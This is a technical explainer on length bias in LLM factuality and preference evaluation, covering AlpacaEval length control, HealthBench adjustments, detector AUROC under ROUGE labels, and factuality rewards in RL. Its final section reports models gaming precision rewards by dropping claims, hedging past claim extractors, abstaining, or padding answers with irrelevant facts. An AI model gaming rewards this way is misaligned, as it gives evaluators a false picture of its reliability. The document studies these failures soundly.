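A single length also won't suit every question. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, brevity controls shortened programming answers by 62%, but a fixed word budget could slightly lengthen answers that were already short, such as those to elementary math problems. A model that would normally answer with a name has to add text to reach 200 words, and any errors in that text come from the length requirement.

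### Cutting answers short

Truncation means grading only the first part of each response, such as the first 100 words. It works on existing answers, but it assumes that the opening of a long answer is comparable to a complete short one. This assumption can fail because a long answer may open with an introduction that a 100-word answer has little room for.

Truncation also tends to discard less accurate text, since GPT-4o's biographies were most precise in their opening sentence. If the model in the twenty-fact example began its long answer with its five most reliable facts, cutting the answer there would raise its precision from 77.5% to 95%. A user would still receive the other fifteen claims.

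Cutting answers to the same length can even create errors. The answer "Many people think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It isn't." is accurate, but a grader who sees only the first sentence might count it as endorsing the myth. Cutting only at the ends of sentences wouldn't prevent this.

### Matching and grouping responses

Matching compares only responses of similar length. It uses answers that the models wrote without special instructions, but an answer's length depends on the question as well as the model.

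Suppose two models are equally knowledgeable, with a precision of 95% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. The terse model writes 100 words on an easy question and 200 on a hard one, while the wordy model writes 200 and 400. If an evaluator compares all the 200-word answers, the terse model scores 80% and the wordy one 95%, because the terse model's answers are to hard questions and the wordy model's are to easy ones. Matching answers by question as well as length would avoid the problem, but in this example no answers would match, because the two models never write the same number of words on the same question.

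AdapAlpaca, a preference test from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), adjusts the length of the reference answer to match the response it is compared with. This works if the reference answers are about equally good at every length. Otherwise, the test compares terse and wordy models with references of different quality.

Grouping responses by length is a looser form of matching. AlpacaEval, the preference test that Dubois and colleagues studied, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. One proposal was to calculate the model's win rate separately for responses longer and shorter than the baseline's, then average the two rates. If a wordy model wrote the shorter response only 15 times, those 15 comparisons would count for half of its score, and changing one verdict among them would move the score by more than three percentage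 points.

### Drawing a curve for each model

An evaluator can also run every model with several length instructions, such as brief, default and detailed, and plot precision against the average length of the answers. The models don't need to follow the instructions exactly, because the plot uses the measured lengths. If one model's curve is higher at every length that both cover, that model is more accurate at equal length. If the curves cross, which model is more accurate depends on the length.

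The main drawback is the cost of grading. Five lengths for each of 183 biographies make 915 responses per model, which would cost about $64 to grade at BAFE's average price and about $450 at SAFE's. The models' curves may also not overlap. If one model writes 100 to 300 words across its settings and another writes 400 to 800, they have no length in common at which to compare them.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used such curves to compare three ways of training a model to write less. They varied the strength of each method, then compared versions that had shortened responses by about the same amount. When responses were about 32% shorter than those of a model trained without length control, one method had an average quality score of 32.3, and the other two scored 29.2 and 29.1. If they had tested each method at only one arbitrary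 strength, the method that shortened responses least could have looked best.

Their lengths include the model's reasoning before its answer, which suits a study of how much computation models use. The relevant length for a hallucination score is that of the text the reader sees and the grader checks.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Regression adjustment uses the responses a model has already written to estimate what it would have scored at another length. Dubois and colleagues brought this approach to preference tests in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from the baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability it gives to the tested model's response being better. They predict that probability from three terms:

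P(model wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term represents the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

where φ is the effect of length, estimated separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so extra text matters less when a response is already much longer than the baseline's. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

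For example, suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the model's predicted chance of winning is 56%. If the response is two standard deviations longer, the chance is 61%, only five points more. Without the length term, both chances fall to 38%.

The table shows win rates when Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise, gave no instruction about length, or asked for as much detail as possible.

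| Model | Raw: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 |

The adjustment almost eliminated the instructions' effect on Mixtral's scores. For the older GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Across all six models, the spread fell from about 25% of the average score to 10%, partly because the adjusted scores were higher. Asking for concise answers can also make them worse as well as shorter, so even a perfect adjustment for length might not remove the whole gap.

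Adjusting for length changed the rankings considerably. The older GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 15.8%, against 34.9% for a tuned version of Mistral whose responses were more than twice as long. After the adjustment, their win rates were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.0%.

The adjusted ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses from anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Agreement with Arena votes doesn't show that a score measures accuracy, since voters may not check facts.

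Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a developer could cheat. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. A simple regression raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% because it treated the failures as an effect of length. They reduced this to 12.2% by adding a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. The table compares their method with grouping and with dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

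| Method | Correlation with Arena | Relative spread across length instructions | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Grouping | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The same distortion could arise without cheating. If a model writes very short answers mainly to questions it cannot answer well, a regression may attribute the poor quality of those answers to their length.

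Arena-Hard v2, a newer preference test with harder prompts, offers a version of this adjustment. The regression that ranks its models can include answer length and formatting, such as headers and lists, as features.

### OpenAI's adjustment for HealthBench

HealthBench is a rubric test of health answers. Graders compare each answer with a list of criteria, and longer answers have more opportunities to meet them. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI began to adjust the scores for length. It ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rose with length, and subtracted that amount:

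adjusted score = raw score − slope × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and raises the score of a shorter one. The slope is 2.99 points for the main version of HealthBench.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
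| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 wrote 2,222 characters more than the reference length, so it lost 13.3 points and fell from first place to last. Its loss of first place is robust, because any slope above about 0.4 would put GPT-5 ahead. Its last place depends more on the estimated slope, because GPT-5.1 would still beat GPT-5.4 if the slope were below about 2.2.

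OpenAI estimated very different slopes for the other versions of the test: 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus slope is probably small because the models already score about 95 on that version, which leaves little room for extra text to raise the score. If OpenAI had used the Professional slope on the main test, GPT-5.1 would have come third.

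The same method can be used on hallucination tests, but HealthBench's slope can't, because it would usually adjust scores in the wrong direction. Longer answers earn more points on HealthBench, so the adjustment lowers their scores. Longer answers also tend to have lower factual precision, so adjusting precision for length would normally raise their scores. Using HealthBench's slope would instead penalize them a second time.

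Other evaluators can estimate their own slope, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does. It ran two models under three prompts to measure the effect of length, calculated the uncertainty by resampling the cases 5,000 times, and then adjusted the scores of ten models. Its reference point is the median length of those models' default answers, which was 1,151 characters for standardized cases. Any answer with a safety-critical error keeps a score of zero, so a dangerous answer can't earn points by being short.

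*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) instead applies OpenAI's slopes to models from other developers. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5. The report gives average response lengths of about 4,100 characters for KMed-31B and 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures imply raw scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment turns KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

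That reversal assumes that KMed-31B gained as much from each extra character as OpenAI's models did. If it gained only half as much, its adjusted score would be between 33 and 34, above the figure given for Claude Opus 5. Running KMed-31B at several verbosity settings would show how much its score rises with each extra character.

### Different slopes for different models

The twenty-fact example shows why a slope estimated on one model can be wrong for another. Precision falls by about 1.2 points per extra claim for a model that states its reliable facts first, but not at all for one that picks facts at random. Applying the first model's slope to the second model's long answer would predict 95% precision for a five-claim answer, when the true figure is 77.5%.

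Dubois and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating a slope for each model. But they estimate each slope from the natural variation in that model's response lengths, and responses that differ in length usually differ in other ways too.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. Answers that covered more of the rubric were both longer and better, which can make judges look biased toward length. Three sets of answers by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 230 characters and three by Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 520, yet the two models' mean scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Sonnet's wordier style did not raise its scores, so a length adjustment based on the correlation within questions would have penalized it unfairly.

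Changing the verbosity setting, as OpenAI did, is less prone to this error because it compares longer and shorter answers from the same models. But it can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra content, since a model asked for more detail usually adds content too.

### Beyond the measured lengths

A slope measured over one range of lengths may not hold outside it. The precision of GPT-4o's biographies, for example, fell fastest between 100 and 200 words. A straight line through the results at those two lengths would predict 85.3% precision at 500 words, but the measured figure was 90.5%.

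Very short answers cause a similar problem for HealthBench. Taken literally, OpenAI's formula would add 12 points to the score of an empty answer. Real answers are longer, but many are now below the 2,000-character reference point. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1,514 characters on HealthBench, and the length adjustment raises its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The older GPT-5.5 Instant averages 1,922 characters, and its score rises from 50.9 to 51.4. The card reports an improvement of 3.6 points, but the raw improvement was 1.2. The other 2.4 points came from writing 408 fewer characters, and they are justified only if the formula's slope is accurate at these lengths.

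*MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, suggests that the relationship between length and score may not be linear. On HealthBench Professional, the system's answers had an average rubric score of 47 out of 100 when they were under 2,000 characters, 68 at 2,000 to 3,000, and 71 at 4,000 to 5,000. OpenAI's slope implies a rise of about 6 points between the last two groups, but the actual rise was 3. Between the first two groups, the score rose by 21 points, far more than the slope implies. These groups contain answers to different questions, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of length alone. Still, they are a good reason to check whether the relationship is linear before fitting a line.

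### When concise answers lose their lead

Adjusting for length can also reverse the result of a factuality test, as it did in the *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* experiment with 50 questions and three prompts. The experiment measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports, which is a form of factual precision.

| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Raw faithfulness | Correlation between length and score | Length-adjusted faithfulness |
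|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | −0.06 | 0.714 |
| Based on the context | 62 | 0.862 | −0.06 | 0.791 |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | −0.46 | 0.824 |

Across the 150 answers, each additional 100 tokens was associated with a 0.126 drop in faithfulness, controlling for prompt and benchmark. The concise answers scored 0.179 higher than the detailed ones before adjusting for length and 0.110 lower afterwards. The adjusted column uses the logarithm of length, but adjusting with the linear slope also reverses the order.

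Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and the detailed answers scored lower because a larger share of their claims lacked support. The adjustment removed that decline. The paper attributes the concise answers' lead to their having fewer claims to check, but that would explain a difference in the number of errors, or in the chance of at least one, rather than in the share of claims that are supported.

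The adjusted figures also rely on a slope that doesn't fit the short answers. Within the two shorter groups, length had almost no relationship with faithfulness, yet the adjustment lowered their scores as if it had. Starting from the middle row of the table, the straight-line version would reach zero faithfulness at about 750 tokens and give impossible negative scores beyond that.

A separate comparison in the same paper had the opposite result. It used one set of questions with both a one-sentence prompt and a longer prompt that told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the context was insufficient. The longer prompt scored higher, at 0.774 against 0.613. Adjusting for answer length reduced its lead from 0.161 to 0.109, which implies that longer answers tended to score better in that sample. The effect of length can therefore change direction with the wording of the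 prompt, even within one study.

### Does adjustment remove real harm?

The main objection to length control is that it can discount errors that readers actually see. If a model writes 500 words where 100 would do, readers still see any false claims in the other 400.

The objection also applies when the adjustment penalizes long answers. OpenAI acknowledges that a longer health answer may be better because it includes valuable information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that longer responses win preference tests mainly because they contain more information. If so, subtracting the whole effect of length also removes some of the credit an answer earned for being useful.

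The usual reply is that raw and adjusted scores measure different things. The raw score describes the answers users get by default, and the adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. This reply works if the evaluator publishes both scores, but not if only the adjusted one appears under a name such as "hallucination rate", because readers will assume it describes the answers they would get.

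A reader who has both the raw and length-adjusted scores can separate the effect of length from the rest of the difference between two models. GPT-5.1's raw HealthBench score was 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.1's extra length added 11.6 points and that it would have scored 3.1 points lower than GPT-5.4 at equal length. OpenAI also publishes each model's average length, so anyone who doubts the slope can redo the calculation with a different one.

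The division is useful because a model's answer length is often easier to change than its knowledge. *MDIA* reports cutting its system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789 by adding a target length to the prompts, partly to avoid OpenAI's penalty. That change alone would reduce the penalty by about 4.7 points. A developer whose model makes more errors only because it writes too much could also set a target length, then measure the raw error rate again to see whether the shorter answers are more accurate.

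## Length bias in tests of hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector estimates the risk that an answer is false without seeing the correct answer. Developers can use one to decide which answers to check or withhold. Answer length can distort tests of detectors because it can affect both the risk scores and the labels that mark which answers are false. If it affects both, a detector that does little more than count words can look very good.

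### How tests score a detector

Most detectors estimate how uncertain the model was. One of the simplest multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token it wrote, and treats a low product as a sign of possible hallucination. This penalizes length directly. If every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be 59% for a five-token answer and 12% for a twenty-token one. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over the tokens. Semantic entropy takes several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

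To test a detector, an evaluator labels a set of answers true or false and compares the labels with the risk scores. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

AUROC = P(a random false answer has a higher risk score than a random true one)

A perfect detector scores 1, and random scores give 0.5. An answer's length can itself serve as a risk score, with longer answers counted as riskier.

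### Four answers and two sets of labels

Many studies have produced the labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It compares an answer with a short reference answer, counting only shared words that appear in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A common rule labels an answer false if it scores below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model's twelve-word answer names the author and gives the expected year, 1813, but the reference is one word long, so the answer scores only 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference, the rule labels every answer of six or more words false, even if it is accurate.

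The table adds three other answers. One is another of their examples, in which a wrong number of episodes passes because the word "episodes" matches. The risk scores in the last column are invented.

| Answer | Reference | Words | True? | ROUGE-L | ROUGE label | Risk from a good detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | 1813 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | True | 0.1 |
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" | 1813 | 12 | Yes | 0.15 | False | 0.2 |
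| "23 episodes" | 24 episodes | 2 | No | 0.50 | True | 0.8 |
| "The first person to walk on the Moon was Buzz Aldrin" | Neil Armstrong | 11 | No | 0.00 | False | 0.9 |

Switching from the true labels to the ROUGE labels lowers the good detector's AUROC from 1 to 0.75 and raises the AUROC of counting words from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1.

### Replacing the ROUGE labels

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers that Mistral 7B gave to questions from Google searches (the NQ-Open dataset). These people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "false" labels, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. Both methods caught about 96% of the false answers, so ROUGE-L's main fault was labeling correct answers false.

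The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the 40% probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. But the gap was also large on the full set of 3,610 questions, where ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers and the judge accepted 39.0%. The prompt had asked for brief answers. When it also included five examples of very short answers, ROUGE accepted 20.9% and the judge 35.8%.

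The choice of labels also changed which detector looked best. On the same dataset, using the prompt without examples, answer length ranked first of these five with ROUGE labels but fourth with the judge's labels, while semantic entropy rose from last to first:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
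| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Eigenscore and eRank both analyze the model's internal activations. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead detector developers.

They report performance drops of up to 45.9%, the figure for perplexity in this table. That percentage is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score, and dividing by the original score gives 31%. However, a useless detector scores 0.5, and perplexity's lead over that baseline shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy over three datasets were slightly higher with the judge's labels.

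Length still detected hallucinations fairly well even with the better labels. When the prompt included examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across the three datasets. That was higher than Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) but lower than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the best length measure was the variation in length between samples, which scored 0.751, below perplexity (0.784) and semantic entropy (0.773).

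The judge's labels also have a weakness, because Janiak and colleagues counted replies that declined to answer as hallucinations. On one dataset, Llama declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions when the prompt included examples. A detector could therefore gain credit for giving "I don't know" a high risk score, even though that reply makes no false claim about the subject.

### Random errors and shared errors

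Wrong labels don't always favor one detector over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labeling errors that are correlated with a detector's scores from those that aren't.

Unrelated errors pull every detector toward 0.5. If *a* is the share of answers labeled false that really are false, and *b* is the share labeled true that really are true, then

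measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares are 90%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. The gap narrows, but the better detector still scores higher, apart from chance variation in the sample. Correlated errors can change which detector scores higher. For example, if the labels wrongly mark long answers as incorrect, a detector that gives long answers high risk scores will get a higher AUROC for matching those mistakes.

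Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, changing only how they labeled the answers. Four people also labeled each of 450 answers. The table shows how strongly some of the labeling methods correlated with answer length and how well they agreed with each person (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Labeling method | Correlation with length | Agreement with people |
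|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| BERTScore, cutoff 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| AlignScore | −0.1 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Prompted language model | 0.0 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

BERTScore compares texts by meaning instead of exact words, but it was as biased by length as ROUGE. Among the methods that agreed well with people, length had the least effect on the two that use a language model as a judge: AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, and an ordinary model with a grading prompt. Both agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference appears in the answer, also avoids the length bias, but a model could score well by listing several answers, as long as one was right.

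The product of token probabilities, used as a detector, had an absolute correlation of about 0.9 with response length. Santilli and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Probes trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation of about 0.7 with length, while those trained on a judge's labels had almost none. Biased labels can therefore bias a detector trained on them, as well as distort its test score.

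A judge can share other biases with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model as both judge and detector, and suggest that vocabulary or writing style could also matter. Hedging may be another shared bias. In the EMBER tests, GPT-4o as judge rejected many correct answers when they were hedged, so a detector that treats "I'm not sure" as a sign of risk would be scored as right for flagging those answers.

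### When length predicts real errors

Santilli and colleagues found that response length was competitive as a hallucination detector when scored against ROUGE labels, but ranked last when scored against a judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues found that length still rivaled some complex methods. The two papers used different sets of models and questions, and the prompt may also matter.

Janiak and colleagues varied the length of answer that the prompt requested. When the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When it asked for a detailed answer, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average length, so word count would have been little use as a detector. Overall accuracy was also lower with the detailed prompt, at 60.4% compared with 69.7% for the brief one. Length can therefore affect how often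 a model is wrong without showing which of its answers are wrong. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the model follows a request for brevity more reliably when it is confident, which would explain why incorrect answers to the brief prompt were longer.

The link between length and hallucination looks stronger in a study of chest X-rays. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three kinds of question about each of 856 images. They labeled the 15,408 outputs mainly by matching keywords against known findings, and counted both omitted and invented findings as hallucinations. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. Outputs with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the rest.

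Much of this comes from mixing different types of question. Answers to yes-or-no questions were short and often free of errors, while answers to requests for a possible diagnosis were long and nearly always contained an error. When Wang and Li analyzed each type separately, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open-ended descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, which is slightly worse than chance.

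Even the figure for diagnoses combines outputs from six models. One of them, BiomedCLIP, selects findings from a fixed list instead of writing text. Its outputs averaged 128 characters, while the other models' diagnoses averaged about 1,400 to 2,750. The published rates imply that BiomedCLIP produced roughly two-thirds of the error-free outputs for this question, so length partly distinguished BiomedCLIP from the other models.

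Wang and Li propose using length to flag outputs for human review, and find that a cutoff of 745 characters works best. But every model's yes-or-no answers averaged under 400 characters, and the five text-writing models' answers to the other two questions averaged over 1,200. For those five, the cutoff mostly separates outputs by which question the user asked, which a hospital would already know.

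*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares answers within narrower ranges of length. It tests 46 uncertainty estimators on three small, older models, using the human labels in RAGTruth for this analysis. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Counting tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty estimators for that model. Within each fifth, however, its AUROC averaged only 0.54 to 0.57, as expected when answers have similar lengths.

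The estimators showed no consistent dependence on length. For Mistral, the product of token probabilities was still informative within each fifth of the answers by length, so length can't explain all of its success. For both Llama models, it fell to around chance or below. An estimator based on the model's attention weights improved from 0.50 to 0.77 as Llama 2 13B's answers got longer, but showed no such trend for Mistral.

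Labels can also be biased against short answers. On a separate test of long answers, the same study counts a response as an error if its F1@K score is below 0.5 with a quota of 32 supported claims. A response with ten claims, all supported, would score 2 × 10 ÷ (10 + 32), or 0.48, and count as an error. With such labels, a detector could appear more accurate by giving short answers high risk scores.

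### Two checks for length

The first check is to report how well length alone performs on the same answers and labels as the detector. If a complex detector scores 0.80 and length scores 0.79, the test gives little reason to prefer the detector. Evaluators should compare the two separately for each model and type of question, because pooling can make length look more useful than it is. A high score for length doesn't prove that the detector relies on it, since two signals can identify the same errors for different reasons.

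The second check is the partial correlation between the detector's scores and length, with correctness held constant. A good detector will usually have some correlation with length if wrong answers tend to be longer, even if it ignores length itself. The partial correlation removes the part that correctness can explain:

partial correlation = (*r*_DL − *r*_DC × *r*_LC) ÷ √((1 − *r*_DC²)(1 − *r*_LC²))

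Here *r* is an ordinary correlation, and D, L and C are the detector's score, length and correctness. Suppose a confidence score correlates at −0.16 with length and 0.60 with correctness, and length correlates at −0.25 with correctness. Correctness accounts for 0.60 × −0.25, or −0.15, of the correlation between score and length, so their partial correlation is only about −0.01.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) applied this check to a detector that needs only one answer. The detector measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few options for the first meaningful token of the answer. It can't count the answer's words because the model hasn't written the rest yet, although the first token may still partly indicate how long the answer will be. Across two sets of trivia questions and three models, the detector's average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for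 a method that compares the meanings of ten sampled answers.

| Model | PopQA: correlation with length, then partial | TriviaQA: correlation with length, then partial |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16, −0.02 | −0.23, −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.13, −0.03 | −0.25, −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.14, −0.04 | −0.11, −0.05 |

Holding correctness constant almost eliminates the correlation on PopQA, but most of it remains on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral, which Gabriel and Wang list as a limitation. The remaining effect is small, since a correlation of −0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variance.

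This check depends on good labels. Gabriel and Wang used a language model to judge correctness. ROUGE labels would partly measure length, so holding labeled correctness constant could hide a detector's reliance on length. An evaluator should therefore first compare a sample of the labels with human judgments, including enough long correct answers to show whether such answers are unfairly marked wrong.

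## What happens when models are trained on these scores

Developers also use factuality scores as training targets. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. If the reward is factual precision, a model can raise it by getting more facts right, but also by leaving out doubtful claims, giving a decade instead of a year, hedging claims so that the claim extractor skips them, or declining to answer.

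### The reward for saying less

Suppose a model could make 40 claims about a subject, and its confidence in them is accurate. It is 99% sure of ten, 90% sure of twenty and 60% sure of the other ten.

| Claims the model keeps | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 33.9 | 6.1 | 84.8% |
| The 30 with at least 90% confidence | 27.9 | 2.1 | 93.0% |
| The 10 with at least 95% confidence | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99.0% |
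| One of those 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

Dropping every claim below 95% confidence raises precision from 85% to 99%, but it removes 24 correct facts along with 6 false ones. Most of the lost facts come from claims that were 90% likely to be true. A reward based only on precision gives the model no reason to write more, because one claim scores as well as ten equally reliable ones.

### Precision, detail and relevance

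A group mostly at Meta tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) score a response with *S* supported claims out of *n* as

reward = *S* ÷ (*n* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *S*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision with an extra 1 in the denominator, which avoids division by zero and penalizes very short answers. In the example, the one-claim answer now scores 0.50, while the ten-claim and thirty-claim answers tie at 0.90. The second part rewards detail, so any positive λ breaks that tie in favor of the thirty-claim answer. The forty-claim answer beats the thirty-claim one only if λ is above about 0.39.

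The third part is there because a model can also add true but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with different versions of the reward. They used VeriScore to measure precision and count claims, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with the original model's. The figures are averages over six prompt sets.

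| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

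Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant but not less detailed. Adding the detail reward made them even less relevant. The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it padded its answers with general statements.

The main published model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but no separate reward for detail. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model and 23% more supported ones, so brevity can't explain its higher precision. The model's answers did get shorter in an earlier stage of training, when it learned to imitate its own most precise answers. Precision rose by 11 points in that stage, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

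No humans checked these results, and VeriScore provided both the reward and the final scores, though different models did the grading. The model may also have partly learned to choose facts that are easy to confirm online, and the claim counts don't show whether its answers became vaguer.

### Other tests on long answers

*Only Say What You Know* reports a rerun of this kind of training on four models, scored with F1@K, which combines precision with a quota of supported claims. The score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Training the models to abstain lowered all four scores sharply, from between 60 and 68 to between 24 and 45.

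Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* When they reran Meta's method, precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per response. They used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted far fewer of the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

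When all five methods were compared on the same base model and prompts, none was significantly better than the untrained model, except for one whose model wrote almost nothing and a small gain for Meta's method after irrelevant claims were removed. Filtering out those claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for every method whose model wrote full answers. The true effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

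Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested brevity more clearly in *From Refuse to Richness*. They gave one reward for responses in which every factual sentence was supported and another for covering the points on a checklist written for each question. The "both" rows below use the average of the two rewards.

| Model and reward | Fully supported responses | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
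| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Both | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Both | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |

With the support reward alone, the DeepSeek model more than doubled its share of fully supported responses, but shorter answers could account for nearly all of the increase. If errors are independent, the untrained model's figures imply that about 8% of its sentences were unsupported. At that rate, 50% of responses with 8.6 sentences would be fully supported, close to the 51.2% that Wang and colleagues measured. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, so shorter answers could explain a little over half of its improvement. These are rough estimates because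 the figures average over four quite different tests.

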